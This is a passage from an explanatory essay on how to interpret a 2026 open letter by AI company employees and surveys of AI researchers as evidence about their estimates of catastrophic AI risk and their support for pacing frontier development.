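In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow beyond people's power to understand or control them, but they gave no probability, and the phrase could mean a risk of 1% or 50%.

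The signatories also asked only for the means to slow down if that proves necessary, which costs much less than slowing down. If such tools would remove a tenth of the risk, at the cost and potential loss used in the earlier example about precautions, anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than 1% likely should support them. Signatories may have had other reasons, such as fear of misuse or a wish for limits that would bind their competitors as well as their own employer. So a signature is good evidence that a person wants governments to prepare, but weak evidence of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

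Surveys about the speed of AI development should be read with the same care. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said the same of faster progress. The questions and respondents differ, so the size of any shift is uncertain. Even if support for slowing down did grow, it could have done so without anyone becoming more afraid of extinction. A researcher who still puts the risk at 5% may have decided that 5% is too high to justify developing AI at full speed.
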